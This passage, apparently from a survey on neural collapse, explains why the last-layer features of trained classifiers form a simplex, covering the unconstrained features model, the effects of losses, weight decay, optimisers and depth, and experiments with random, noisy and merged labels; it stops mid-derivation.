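The scores contain the product of $W$ and $H$, both of which are variables, so the problem is not convex, and gradient descent could in principle get stuck at a poor local minimum. Zhu and colleagues rule this out for the model when there are more feature dimensions than classes. They prove that every critical point, where the slope of the objective is zero in every direction, is either a global minimum, and so a simplex solution, or a strict saddle. At a strict saddle, the objective curves downwards in at least one direction, so a small push can restart the descent.

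When all weights and features are zero, every class has probability $1/C$, so for ten classes the loss is $\log 10$, or about 2.30. The slope is zero at this point because the scores are products of weights and features, so changing only one of the two leaves the scores the same. But growing both together in the shape of a simplex lowers the objective, unless the penalties are too strong.

The proof replaces $W$ and $H$ by the table of scores $Z=WH$. For a given $Z$, the smallest possible value of $\frac12(\|W\|_F^2+\|H\|_F^2)$ is the nuclear norm of $Z$, the sum of its singular values, which is a convex function. The whole problem is therefore convex in $Z$ and has no poor local minima. Zhu and colleagues then show that at any critical point of the original problem that does not solve the convex one, there is a direction along which the objective decreases. They construct it from a direction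 in feature space orthogonal to all the weight vectors, which is why they need more dimensions than classes. They conjectured that having as many dimensions as classes would be enough. *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with $d=K$* (2024) takes up that case.

Known results about strict saddles imply that gradient descent from a random start almost surely reaches a simplex solution of the model. Zhu and colleagues also trained ResNet18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ordinary gradient descent, Adam and L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss. All their measures of collapse approached zero with all three methods, but accuracy on test images differed noticeably. They concluded that collapse does not depend on the optimiser, but this was too broad, because Zhao and colleagues found weaker collapse with AdamW. The results may differ because AdamW shrinks the weights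 in a separate step instead of following the slope of a penalised loss, and so does not minimise the theorem's objective.

### Training without weight decay

Mixon and colleagues used squared error without weight decay. That loss does not single out the simplex, because many arrangements have zero error. For example, when there are more feature dimensions than classes, we can shift the features of one dog photograph by any vector perpendicular to all the weight vectors without changing its scores, but the features of the dog photographs then no longer share one point.

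In their simulations, with three classes, three images per class and 15 feature dimensions, gradient descent still approached a simplex if it started with weights and features close to zero. The smaller the starting values, the closer it came. Their analysis gives a reason. Early in training, the part of the starting values in which features match the weights of their class and the weights sum to zero grows exponentially, while everything else stays bounded. If training starts entirely within this part, each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $WW^\top$ changes at the rate

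$$\lambda' = 2\lambda(\sqrt n-\lambda).$$

Every positive eigenvalue therefore ends at $\sqrt n$, however small it was at the start. Once $C-1$ eigenvalues reach this common value, the weight vectors spread equally in $C-1$ directions and form a simplex. Mixon and colleagues have only the simulations as evidence that training from a general small random start stays close enough to this route.

Cross-entropy without weight decay poses a different problem, because no finite weights minimise it. Earlier proofs showed that training approaches a critical point of a related maximum-margin problem, but could not rule out a saddle point. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, prove that training approaches the simplex from a special class of starting values. They build these values from Hadamard matrices, which are square tables of 1s and −1s with perpendicular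 rows, and their construction requires the number of classes to be a power of two.

Even then, training may not approach the simplex directly. With eight or more classes, they found starting values from which the distance to the simplex grows at first. Training can also stay near a saddle arbitrarily long, because cross-entropy changes ever more slowly as the scores grow. Garrod and colleagues argue that training avoids these cases when it starts from ordinary small random values.

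The simplex appears for different reasons in the two set-ups, and neither reason involves the images. With cross-entropy and weight decay, it is the only optimal shape. With unpenalised squared error, its appearance depends partly on the starting values.

### A classifier that never learns

If the final weights always end up as a simplex frame, there should be no need to learn them. Zhu and colleagues tested this by setting the weights to

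$$W^\top=P\,M^\star$$

before training and keeping them there. Here $M^\star$ is the simplex matrix from the definition of the frame, and $P$ places it in the first $C$ coordinates of feature space and leaves the others at zero. The earlier layers and the constants $b_c$ learned as usual. With this classifier, the numbering of the classes alone determined which class went to which corner, before the network had processed a single image.

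In experiments with ResNet18 on MNIST, and with ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the features collapsed to the same extent whether the classifier was fixed or learned, and training and test accuracy were essentially the same. This included the ResNet50, which was trained with data augmentation to an accuracy of about 95%. Networks with only as many feature dimensions as classes also performed about as well as wider ones. A ResNet50 normally has 2,048 feature dimensions. Fixing the classifier would remove about 8% of the trainable parameters of a ResNet50 for ImageNet, and more than half of those of ShuffleNet, a much smaller network.

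On these datasets, the network did not need to learn which classes should be close together in the last layer, because it could achieve the same accuracy with positions that a researcher had chosen without looking at the images. The earlier layers still had to learn enough about the images to send new photographs of dogs to the right corner. The choice of frame can also matter, since Zhu and colleagues tested only one standard frame, and Gao and colleagues found that models with rotated or relabelled frames performed very differently on new images.

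### Other losses

The derivation used cross-entropy, but only a few of its properties matter. Zhou, You and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Losses Created Equal*, identify the main one. Write $z_k$ for the score of class $k$. They consider losses that satisfy

$$L(z,y_c)\;\ge\;\varphi\Big(\sum_{k\neq c}(z_k-z_c)\Big),$$

with equality only when all the wrong classes have the same score. They also require $\varphi$ to have a unique minimum after one adds a penalty on the size of its argument, and the minimum must not favour a wrong class. For any such loss, they prove that the global minima of the unconstrained features model are simplex solutions.

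Two common variants of cross-entropy also qualify. Label smoothing replaces the one-hot label with a softer target. With ten classes and the usual setting of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently. Both variants change the penalty for a mistake, but they still treat all wrong classes alike. The guarantee against poor local minima is weaker for focal loss, since Zhou and colleagues proved it only where the probability of the correct class is at least 0.21.

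Zhou and colleagues also trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs with these three losses and with squared error. All four losses led to small values of the collapse measures. The largest networks, after the longest training, had nearly the same test accuracy with every loss, but accuracy differed clearly between losses when networks were smaller or trained for less time. The researchers infer that the reported advantages of one loss over another come from training that stops short of the optimum. They also mention losses that others designed to prevent the variation within classes from collapsing.

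With squared error, the shape depends on the bias constants $b_c$. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) proves that without a bias, but with weight decay on weights and features, the class means at the optimum form an orthogonal frame, meaning they have equal lengths and every pair is at 90°. With an unpenalised bias, they form a simplex, as *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (2026) recounts. If the objective penalises the bias too, the result depends on the strengths of all three penalties, and according to *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) the class means may not form a simplex.

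The difference comes from what the weights and features have to fit. Squared error pulls the scores towards the one-hot labels, which are perpendicular to each other. Without a bias, the product $WH$ has to fit these labels on its own. A free bias can fit their average, $1/C$ for every class, which leaves $WH$ to fit the centred labels, and these form a simplex. Cross-entropy favours a simplex even without a bias, because adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the average weight vector $\bar w$ from every $w_c$ therefore leaves the loss unchanged and reduces the weight-decay penalty.

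The angles of a simplex and an orthogonal frame differ by only 6.4° for ten classes and by almost nothing for 1,000. Subtracting the global mean from an orthogonal frame also turns it into a simplex, so the standard NC2 measurements on centred class means cannot distinguish the two. The weights can be used to distinguish them because they do not sum to zero in an orthogonal frame. For ten classes, comparing these weights with the centred class means gives an NC3 distance of about 0.10 instead of zero. Leaving out just ten constants therefore changes the optimal geometry, even with the same images and labels.

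### Why no pair of classes can be closer

A simplex and an orthogonal frame both put every pair of classes at the same angle. A symmetry argument explains this without the inequalities above. If the classes are equally large and the loss treats them all alike, we can start from an arrangement with the lowest possible loss and swap the positions of "dog" and "ship", moving both their features and their weight vectors, without changing the total loss. The new arrangement is therefore also optimal.

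If there is also only one optimum, apart from rotations, the new arrangement must be a rotated copy of the old one, with the same angles and lengths. The angle between "cat" and "dog" must therefore equal the angle between "cat" and "ship". The same reasoning applies to every exchange, so all pairs have equal angles and all class vectors have equal lengths. The argument does not determine the angle itself, which depends on the loss and on the bias, as with squared error.

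Four classes in a plane show why uniqueness is essential. They form a square, and the three ways to choose which classes sit at opposite corners all have the same loss. Exchanging two classes turns one optimal square into another, so the set of optima is symmetric even though no single square is. Buchannan and colleagues note that the angles between pairs of classes may vary whenever there are too few dimensions for a simplex. The loss then does not determine which classes are neighbours, and the images could influence the choice.

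With enough dimensions, the convex form of the problem rules out an uneven optimum. Averaging the score tables of an optimal arrangement and all its relabelled versions gives a table that treats every pair of classes alike. Because the objective is convex in the scores, this average does at least as well as the originals. The equality conditions in the derivation then exclude any uneven optimum. The argument fails for the four classes in a plane because the average of the three squares needs a third dimension. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) shows that, for a related loss with unit-length weights and features, the optimal simplex is unique up to a rotation and a relabelling of the classes.

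A loss that treats some pairs of classes differently from others gives a different shape. *Neural Collapse in Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression* (Ma, Obuchi and Tanaka, 2025) applies the unconstrained features model to classes with a natural order, such as age groups. The classifier has only one weight vector $w$. It computes the score $w\cdot h$ and picks the class by the interval the score falls in, with the intervals in class order. Since the loss depends on the features only through this score, any part of $h$ perpendicular to $w$ adds to the penalty without lowering the loss.

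At the optimum, the features of each class again collapse to one point, but all the points lie along a single line in the order of the labels. With very weak weight decay and a symmetric model of the probabilities, each class's score settles at the middle of its interval, except for the two end classes if their intervals have no outer limit. Ma and colleagues observed the same pattern in networks they trained on photographs of faces, sorted into five-year age groups. The model predicts the ordered line from the label order that the researchers built into the loss, without using the fact that people of similar ages look alike.

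## Does the explanation hold for networks that see real inputs?

The main objection to the unconstrained features model is that it explains the simplex by leaving out the images. In a real network, the features are a function of the pixels, but the model lets any vector serve as an image's features. Hong and Ling (2024) argue in *Beyond Unconstrained Features* that the model therefore has nothing to do with how the training data relate to their labels, so studying collapse in it amounts to studying an optimisation problem.

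Real images could change the outcome in several ways. The earlier layers may be unable to send every photograph of a dog to the same point, or they may need very large weights to do it. If they need large weights, ordinary weight decay could favour another arrangement, because it penalises those weights and not the features themselves. Training may also stop at a suboptimal solution.

### Very deep residual networks and transformers

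In a residual network, each block adds a correction to the features it receives and passes on the sum, $x+f(x)$. Transformers, the networks behind language models, do the same and also have attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the input. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, prove that for both architectures, every global minimum of cross-entropy or squared error with weight decay gets closer to full collapse as the number of blocks grows.

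The proof relies on the fact that many small corrections need less total squared weight than one large correction. Suppose the features are a single number, and the network has to turn 1 into $e\approx 2.72$. If each of $L$ blocks multiplies its input by $1+x$, then $(1+x)^L=e$. A single block needs $x=1.72$, whose square is 2.95. With ten blocks, $x$ is 0.105 and the squares add up to 0.11. With a hundred, they add up to 0.010.

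In a deep enough network, the penalty on the earlier layers therefore almost vanishes, and the images no longer affect which arrangement of features minimises the training objective. Only the loss and the penalty on the final classifier remain. A normalisation layer fixes the length of the features, so the remaining problem is a version of the unconstrained features model.

For a whole training set, the proof constructs a network in which successive groups of blocks each move one image along a smooth path to its destination. The images only have to differ from one another, so, as in the unconstrained features model, the construction would work just as well for random noise or for photographs with arbitrary labels.

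This construction needs at least 50,000 blocks for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, far more than any ordinary network has. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that the optimum's distance from full collapse shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the number of blocks, so halving it takes four times as many. They also trained networks with 2 to 34 blocks for 5,000 epochs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews. The measures of collapse improved with depth, though the researchers left out runs that had not converged.

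The theorem assumes that each block's correction uses one layer of weights. Many standard designs use two, so the correction in the example becomes a product of two weights, $x^2$. The squared weights add up to about 2 however many blocks there are, so the penalty on the earlier layers no longer vanishes. For these networks, the proof works only if weight decay on the earlier layers weakens as depth grows. With constant weight decay, the optimum for some datasets never approaches collapse, and the images can matter at any depth.

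### What gradient descent can reach

Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) prove in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* that training by gradient descent with squared error and weight decay produces NC1, the collapse of each class to a point, under several conditions. The first layer must have at least as many units as there are training images, and no later layer may be wider than the one before it. The network must end in at least two linear layers, with no nonlinear function between them. The proof also requires suitable starting weights and a smooth nonlinear function whose slope never reaches zero, which excludes the ordinary ReLU.

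The proof shows how weight decay removes the freedom that squared error alone leaves, to shift an image's features perpendicular to the final weight vectors. Let $W_L$ be the final layer's weights and $W_{L-1}$ those of the linear layer before it, and consider the difference

$$D = W_L^\top W_L - W_{L-1}W_{L-1}^\top.$$

Gradient descent with very small steps leaves $D$ unchanged, because it changes both products by the same amount. Weight decay shrinks both products, so $D$ shrinks exponentially. Once $D$ is zero, $W_{L-1}$ has no output in the directions that $W_L$ maps to zero, so photographs with the same scores must have the same features.

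The proof also suggests why collapse comes late. The time the proof allows for fitting the labels grows like $\log(1/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, while the time for $D$ to shrink grows like $1/\lambda$. When weight decay is weak, most of the collapse would therefore happen after the network has fitted the labels, as in the terminal phase.

Equal spacing (NC2) and alignment with the weights (NC3) require more. The network has no bias terms, so the target shape is an orthogonal frame, in which the final weight matrix has a condition number of 1 (its largest and smallest singular values are equal). If $L$ linear layers together have condition number 100 and $D$ is zero for every neighbouring pair, each layer has condition number $100^{1/L}$. This is 10 for two layers, 2.2 for six and 1.26 for twenty, so more linear layers give more even spacing.

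This works only if the condition number of the whole product stays bounded. Jacot and colleagues prove that it does at global minima and give a weaker guarantee for solutions that remain stable at large learning rates. When they put one to six linear layers on top of a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, more layers made the spacing more even but hardly changed NC1. Ordinary classifiers have only one linear layer after the last nonlinear function, so the theorem does not apply to the networks in which Papyan and colleagues found neural collapse.

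### When the images decide

Both results are for networks deep or wide enough to place the features of their training images almost freely. Hong and Ling study networks without that capacity. Their loss penalises the features directly, as in the unconstrained features model, so any difference from that model must come from what the network can compute.

The smallest network has a single hidden layer, in which each unit computes $\max(0, w\cdot x)$ for an image $x$. These outputs cannot be negative, so the class means can be perpendicular only if no unit is active for two classes. Full collapse also requires each unit to have the same output for every image of a class. A unit that is active for dogs therefore needs $w\cdot x$ to equal the same positive number for every dog image. For CIFAR-10, that means 5,000 equations in 3,072 unknowns, which in general have no solution. Widening the layer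 does not help, because each added unit must satisfy the same kind of equations.

With fewer images or more pixels, the equations have solutions, but the unit must also output zero for the images of every other class. This is easier when the signal-to-noise ratio, the distance between classes relative to the spread within each class, is high. For classes that form Gaussian clouds of moderate dimension, Hong and Ling find that collapse depends mainly on this ratio and not on the network's width. With one more hidden layer, a sufficiently wide first layer is enough for collapse.

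So the properties of the inputs that matter are their dimension relative to the number of images and how well the classes are already separated. These properties matter most when the network has little capacity to separate the classes itself.

Width alone does not produce collapse either. In *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?*, Kothapalli and Tirer (2024) study networks with one hidden layer in the limit of infinite width. They compare two kernels, functions that give the dot product of the features of any two inputs. One describes the network before training. The other, the neural tangent kernel, describes training with a very small learning rate, during which the features barely change. For Gaussian data, they prove that the neural tangent kernel's features are no more collapsed than those of the kernel before training.

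Earlier researchers had used the same tangent kernel to explain how wide networks reach zero training loss. A network can therefore fit its labels without collapsing, and collapse requires the features to change in response to the data. A third kernel, which depends on the training data, gave lower NC1 values. It matched small networks reasonably well when a linear boundary could separate the classes, but it could fail when none could or when the classes were unbalanced.

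Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) follow such a change in the features through training in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*. They assume that any two inputs have a positive dot product if they belong to the same class and a negative one if they don't. Raw photographs cannot meet this condition because pixel values are never negative. Centring the data can help, and Min and colleagues report that simple real data meet the condition approximately. They train a network with one hidden layer by gradient descent with infinitely small steps, starting from very small weights and using no weight decay.

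Early in training, while the weights are still tiny, each hidden unit turns towards the inputs of one class and away from the rest, which makes the features of different classes perpendicular. Later, as the loss approaches zero and the weights grow, the pull towards the maximum margin aligns the features within each class. But they collapse only to a line:

$$h_i = s_k\,(u_k\cdot x_i)\,\phi_k.$$

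All inputs $x_i$ of class $k$ share the feature direction $\phi_k$, but the length of the features depends on how far the input extends along $u_k$, the maximum-margin direction for that class. If this projection is three times as large for one dog photograph as for another, the first photograph's features are three times as long. The factor $s_k$ also depends on the margin of the class. The images therefore affect the lengths of the features but not the angles between classes, and a layer that scales all features to the same length would remove the effect on length.

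### Optimisers and weight decay

In the last result, collapse occurs without weight decay, but only in the limit of endless training. Zhao and colleagues found that weight decay was essential for collapse with all six optimisers they tested, although they trained for only 200 epochs and concede that collapse might eventually occur without it. They trained ResNet9 and VGG9 networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and varied the learning rate, momentum and weight decay for each optimiser.

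The six optimisers form three pairs. In each pair, one optimiser uses coupled weight decay, which adds the slope of the penalty to the slope of the loss before computing the step, and the other uses decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights separately. The first pair is based on gradient descent, for which the two kinds of decay are equivalent when there is no momentum. The other two are based on Adam and on Signum, which uses only the sign of a running average of slopes. The table gives results for one setting, a ResNet9 trained on Fashion-MNIST. All three measures are zero at full collapse.

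| Optimiser | Weight decay | Sum of weight vectors | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD (gradient descent) | coupled | 0.0002 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGDW | decoupled | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | coupled | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | decoupled | 5.33 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Signum | coupled | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SignumW | decoupled | 3,186 | 1.15 | 1.40 |

Zhao and colleagues prove that, with either form of weight decay, gradient descent shrinks the sum of the weight vectors exponentially to zero. The table gives the squared length of this sum per class. Because the class probabilities add up to one, the gradients of the cross-entropy with respect to the weight vectors add up to zero. The cross-entropy therefore never changes the sum, and weight decay shrinks it.

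An optimiser that uses only the sign of each slope breaks this balance. Suppose the features already form a simplex of ten classes. In each coordinate, the slope has one sign for one weight vector and the opposite sign for the other nine. Because the optimiser ignores the slopes' sizes, the ten steps add up to eight units instead of zero. Under decoupled weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the quantity in the table then grows to $(C-2)^2/\lambda^2$ for $C$ classes. Under coupled weight decay, the penalty can reverse the sign of a step once the weights are large, and a suitable schedule of falling learning rates brings the sum back to zero. The proof covers only this simplified case with fixed features, but Adam and AdamW behaved similarly in a small experiment.

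The choice of settings also matters. Zhao and colleagues compared each optimiser's lowest NC3 among runs with more than 99% training accuracy. It was 0.10 for SGDW, 0.13 for SGD and 0.17 for Adam, so decoupling weight decay does not prevent collapse under gradient descent. The best AdamW run still had an NC3 of 0.49, but its NC1 was 0.01 and its NC2 was 0.14, the lowest of the four.

The features in that AdamW run had collapsed to nearly equally spaced points, and only the classifier weights were misaligned with them. AdamW is therefore less of an exception when the question is why different networks have similar features. In a further test on MNIST, Zhao and colleagues gradually shifted weight decay from decoupled to coupled while keeping the total fixed. NC2 and NC3 improved steadily, while accuracy on held-out images hardly changed.

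### Depth, width and the activation function

Rupa's experiments show how much other settings affect collapse, though most settings had only three runs. A plain network with five hidden layers on MNIST met the strict criterion, an NC1 below 0.01, after about 380 epochs with weight decay of $10^{-5}$ and after about 290 with $5\times10^{-5}$. Too much weight decay can also prevent collapse, since none of the three runs with $5\times10^{-4}$ met the criterion and NC1 stalled near 0.03.

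Wider networks collapsed sooner, after 257 epochs with 1,024 units per layer and 383 with 128. Among these plain networks, those with seven hidden layers took longer than those with five, at 340 epochs compared with 297. Networks that used ReLU as their activation, or nonlinear function, met the strict criterion, but with SiLU, a smooth alternative, NC1 levelled off just above 0.05. Kothapalli and Tirer likewise found, in theory and in experiments, that the activation function affects NC1.

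The results also depended on the images. The plain network met the strict criterion on MNIST but levelled off before reaching it on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-20 met it on both, after 110 epochs on MNIST and 660 on CIFAR-10. The average length of its features at that point was 5.9 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, so the dataset affected the size of the frame but not its ideal shape.

### A better solution than the simplex

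In *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) show that some deep networks allow a better arrangement than the simplex or the orthogonal frame, which all the results so far treat as the best, whether or not a network reaches it. They extend the unconstrained features model by adding several weight layers, separated by ReLUs, after the free features. They use squared-error loss and apply weight decay to every layer. With three such layers and at least ten classes, or four or more layers and at least six classes, they construct a solution whose loss plus weight-decay penalty is lower than that of the collapsed orthogonal frame.

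Their explanation begins with linear layers. If a matrix is the product of $L$ others, the smallest possible penalty on those $L$ matrices is proportional to $\sum_i s_i^{2/L}$, where the $s_i$ are the singular values of the product. Features that use ten dimensions with singular values of 1 give a sum of 10 for every $L$. Features that use five dimensions with singular values of 2 also give 10 for $L=2$, but 7.1 for $L=4$ and 5.7 for $L=10$. In a deep network, the penalty therefore depends mostly on the number of dimensions, which favours low-rank features.

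Five dimensions can still be enough to separate ten classes. Five coordinates form ten pairs, so each class can have its own pair. In the middle layers, the features of a class are 1 in its two coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The last hidden layer has one unit for each pair, and each unit subtracts its pair's two coordinates and adds the other three. The result is 2 if the class and the unit share no coordinates, 0 if they share one and −2 if they share both. After the ReLU, each class therefore activates only the three units that share no coordinates with it. The ten feature vectors are linearly independent, so the final layer can produce all ten one-hot labels.

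These classes are not equally spaced. In the last hidden layer, once the global mean is subtracted, the cosine between two classes is 0.05 if they share a coordinate and −0.43 if they don't. In a simplex of ten classes, it would be −0.11 for every pair. All images of a class still map to one point, and Súkeník and colleagues prove that this holds at every optimum of their model. The low-rank bias therefore undermines NC2 but not NC1.

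The model does not determine which classes share a coordinate, because every assignment gives the same total. As with four classes in a plane, the images could influence which classes become neighbours. If independently trained networks agreed on those neighbours, the loss and weight decay in this model would not explain their agreement.

In practice, gradient descent does not always find the low-rank solutions. In experiments by Súkeník and colleagues, strong weight decay, high learning rates and narrow layers led to low rank. Weak weight decay, low learning rates or wide layers gave higher-rank solutions, which were often collapsed even though they were not optimal. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that when training produces deep collapse, the cause is a bias of the optimisation procedure. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) extends the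 result to cross-entropy and proposes that training reaches collapsed solutions more often because they are more prevalent in the loss landscape than other critical points.

The low-rank result is compatible with the theorem about very deep residual networks because the architectures differ. In a plain network, every layer needs non-zero weights to pass on each dimension of the features, so each extra dimension adds to the penalty at every layer. A residual block with zero weights passes on its input unchanged and adds nothing to the penalty, which removes the advantage of low rank, as Súkeník and colleagues note in their 2025 paper. The linear layers of Jacot and colleagues avoid the low-rank solution for a different reason: the one-hot labels of ten classes have rank ten, and linear layers cannot restore a dimension that an earlier layer has removed. The ReLU in the low-rank construction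 can restore such dimensions.

### How far the objective alone is responsible

The training objective, including weight decay, imposes the simplex when the classes are balanced, the labels are one-hot, and a very deep residual network of the kind in the 2025 theorem is close to its optimum. For most networks that people train, it is more exact to say that the objective, the regularisation, the optimiser and the network's capacity impose it together.

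Images also affect the outcome, but mostly in ways that are not evidence of shared concepts. They influence how closely and how quickly a network approaches the frame, and how long its features are. The equal spacing does not come from similarity between the things in the photographs in any of these proofs. Resemblances between classes can affect the angles more when a network stops short of collapse, or when several uneven arrangements are equally good.

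## What happens when the labels do not match the images?

In an ordinary training set, photographs with the same label also look alike, so either the label or the appearance could be drawing their features together. Several research groups have separated the two by keeping the photographs and changing the labels.

### Random labels

Zhu and colleagues replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one. Each new class then contains, on average, 500 photographs from each of the ten original classes, such as dogs and ships. The photographs in a new class share nothing that distinguishes them from those in the other classes, so a network can fit the labels only by memorising individual photographs.

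The researchers trained plain four-layer networks and ResNet18s of several widths. Networks that were wide enough reached zero training error, and their features collapsed towards a simplex. Narrower networks had higher training error, and their features collapsed less.

The appearance of the photographs cannot explain this simplex. In a collapsed network, the features of two dog photographs with different random labels are at different corners, and those of a dog and a ship with the same label are at the same corner. The unconstrained features model predicts this outcome because it leaves out the images. But the effect of width shows that the model's assumption of free features is realistic only for networks with enough capacity.

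Zhu and colleagues concluded that the input has minimal influence on collapse in such networks. But their measures grouped the photographs only by random label, so they could not have detected whether the 500 dogs in a random class ended up slightly closer to one another than to the ships.

### Partly wrong labels

Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022, *Memorization-Dilation*) studied training sets in which most labels were correct. They took two classes from each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and redrew between 2.5% and 40% of the training labels at random. With two classes, about half of the redrawn labels were correct by chance, so at most about 20% of all labels were wrong. The networks had nine hidden layers of 2,048 units each.

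Suppose the two classes are dogs and ships, and one photograph of a dog has the label "ship". To fit that label, the earlier layers have to move the photograph's features to those of the ships. The weight changes that do this also shift the features of similar-looking dogs, including dogs outside the training set.

To measure this effect, Nguyen and colleagues added up how far the training images with redrawn labels had moved from the average test image of their true class. They called this sum "total memorisation". They also computed NC1 on test images to measure how widely each class spread. With cross-entropy, the square root of this NC1 rose roughly linearly with memorisation, until memorisation became large. Label smoothing followed the same line but led to less memorisation at the same noise level. Its test clusters were therefore tighter, and its test accuracy was higher in almost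 every case.

They then built this relationship into a version of the unconstrained features model. Let $d$ be the distance between the two class points, $\eta$ the share of redrawn labels and $r$ the spread of the correctly labelled images. Moving the mislabelled images all the way to the point of their given label requires a relative spread of

$$\frac{r}{d} = \frac{\eta\, d}{C},$$

where the constant $C$ stands for the network's limited capacity. Since spread raises the loss on the correctly labelled images, the optimum is a compromise between fitting the wrong labels and keeping the clusters tight. Label smoothing makes $d$ smaller, so memorisation requires less relative spread. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, at low noise, the optimal relative spread is smaller with label smoothing than with cross-entropy.

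This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the choice of loss hardly mattered for their largest networks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest the difference comes from label noise and limited capacity, both of which Zhou and colleagues' setting excluded. Nguyen and colleagues' model has only two classes and leaves out the memorisation of correctly labelled images, which also occurs.

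### Five labels for ten kinds of photograph

Wrong labels force a network to separate images that look alike. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) also tests the reverse, giving the same label to images that look different. Its Coarse CIFAR-10 dataset merges the ten classes into five: aeroplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with lorries. The pairing is arbitrary and follows the numbering of the classes. Randomly chosen pairs led to the same observations.

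They trained a ResNet-18 on these five labels for 350 epochs. NC1 and NC2, computed for the merged classes, fell as they do in ordinary training, so by the standard measures the network's last-layer features had collapsed to five points.

Yang and colleagues then compared the features by the ten original classes, which the network had never received as labels. For each pair of original classes $i$ and $j$, they computed the average squared distance between the features of an image from one and an image from the other:

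$$D_{ij} = \operatorname{Ave}_{u,v}\,\|h_{u,i} - h_{v,j}\|^2.$$

Here $h_{u,i}$ denotes the features of the $u$-th image of class $i$, and the average is over all pairs of images $u$ and $v$. The $D_{ij}$ form a ten-by-ten class-distance matrix, whose diagonal entries $D_{ii}$ measure the spread within each original class. Subtracting the average of $D_{ii}$ and $D_{jj}$ from $D_{ij}$ gives the squared distance between the means of the two classes. The matrix therefore shows whether dogs and aeroplanes have different means despite their shared label.

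| Pair of photographs | Distance if only the images matter | Distance if only the labels matter | Distance at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dogs | small | small | smallest |
| A dog and an aeroplane (same label) | large | small | small, but larger than for two dogs |
| A dog and a ship (different labels) | large | large | large |

Early in training, distances were small mainly within the original classes, so the features were forming ten clusters even though the network had only five labels to fit. The merged pairs moved together later, and the five label clusters dominated after training accuracy reached 100%. But even at the end, dog images were closer to other dog images than to aeroplane images.

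### Recovering the ten classes

To find out how much of the original classification was left, Yang and colleagues tried to reconstruct it from the trained network's features. They mapped the features of each merged class to a plane with t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together, and split the result into two clusters with the k-means algorithm. They then used the ten resulting labels to train a new linear classifier on the network's original features, and tested it on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set.

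The classifier assigned more than 93% of the test photographs to the correct class out of ten, close to the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If it had identified every merged class but guessed between the two kinds of photograph in each, it would have scored 50%. A linear classifier trained on the true labels did about as well as the one trained on reconstructed labels.

The procedure did use some outside information. The researchers told the algorithm to look for two clusters in each merged class. Because the clusters were unlabeled, they also tried every way of matching them to the original classes and reported the best result. With two clusters in each of five merged classes, there are only 32 sensible matchings, so picking the best one can't account for an accuracy of 93%.

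The result shows that the information was present and easy to extract, including from new photographs. The gap between the clusters may still have been small, because t-SNE does not preserve the scale of distances, and a linear classifier can reach high accuracy by multiplying a small difference by large weights.

Exact collapse would erase this information, so Yang and colleagues extended one run to 1,000 epochs. The distance matrix and t-SNE plots still showed the original classes. The researchers concluded that the labels do not eliminate the influence of the images, at least within a normal training budget.

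### Merged classes that look alike

The network may have kept dogs and aeroplanes apart because they have little in common. CIFAR-100 allows a test with more similar classes, because its 100 classes are officially grouped into 20 superclasses of five. Beavers and dolphins, for example, both belong to the aquatic mammals superclass. Yang and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on the official superclasses and another on 20 random groups of five.

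With the official superclasses, only some hidden classes were distinguishable. In one group of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, but both were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Among the invertebrates, crabs and lobsters overlapped, while the other three classes were more distinct. The hidden classes were much better separated when the groups were random. These comparisons rely on t-SNE plots judged by eye, but they suggest that the structure within a label depends on how different the images are, roughly as people would judge it.

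*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) offers a theory that fits the overlapping classes. It assumes that all images of a superclass share some features and that each subclass also has its own features, which are rarer in the training set. A network trained on superclass labels learns the shared features well but can barely detect the subclass features by the end of training. For example, wheels might be enough to recognise both a bicycle and a motorcycle. Deer and lorries have no comparable feature in common that the other merged classes lack, so the network has to learn to recognise each separately.

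### How images with the same label can have different features

Yang and colleagues prove that such separation can arise in a small network. Their inputs come from four Gaussian clusters with perpendicular means of length $\tau$. Clusters 1 and 2 have the label +1, and clusters 3 and 4 have the label −1. The network has one hidden layer, and its output is the sum of the hidden units. After a certain number of training steps, the hidden features of two inputs from cluster 1 are much more similar than those of one input from cluster 1 and one from cluster 2, even though both clusters have the same label.

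The separation comes from the random starting weights. Let $\zeta$ be the dot product of a hidden unit's weights with the mean of cluster 1. While the outputs are small, a training step of size $\eta$ (here the learning rate) changes it by about

$$\Delta\zeta \approx \tfrac{1}{8}\,\eta\,\tau^2\,\zeta^2.$$

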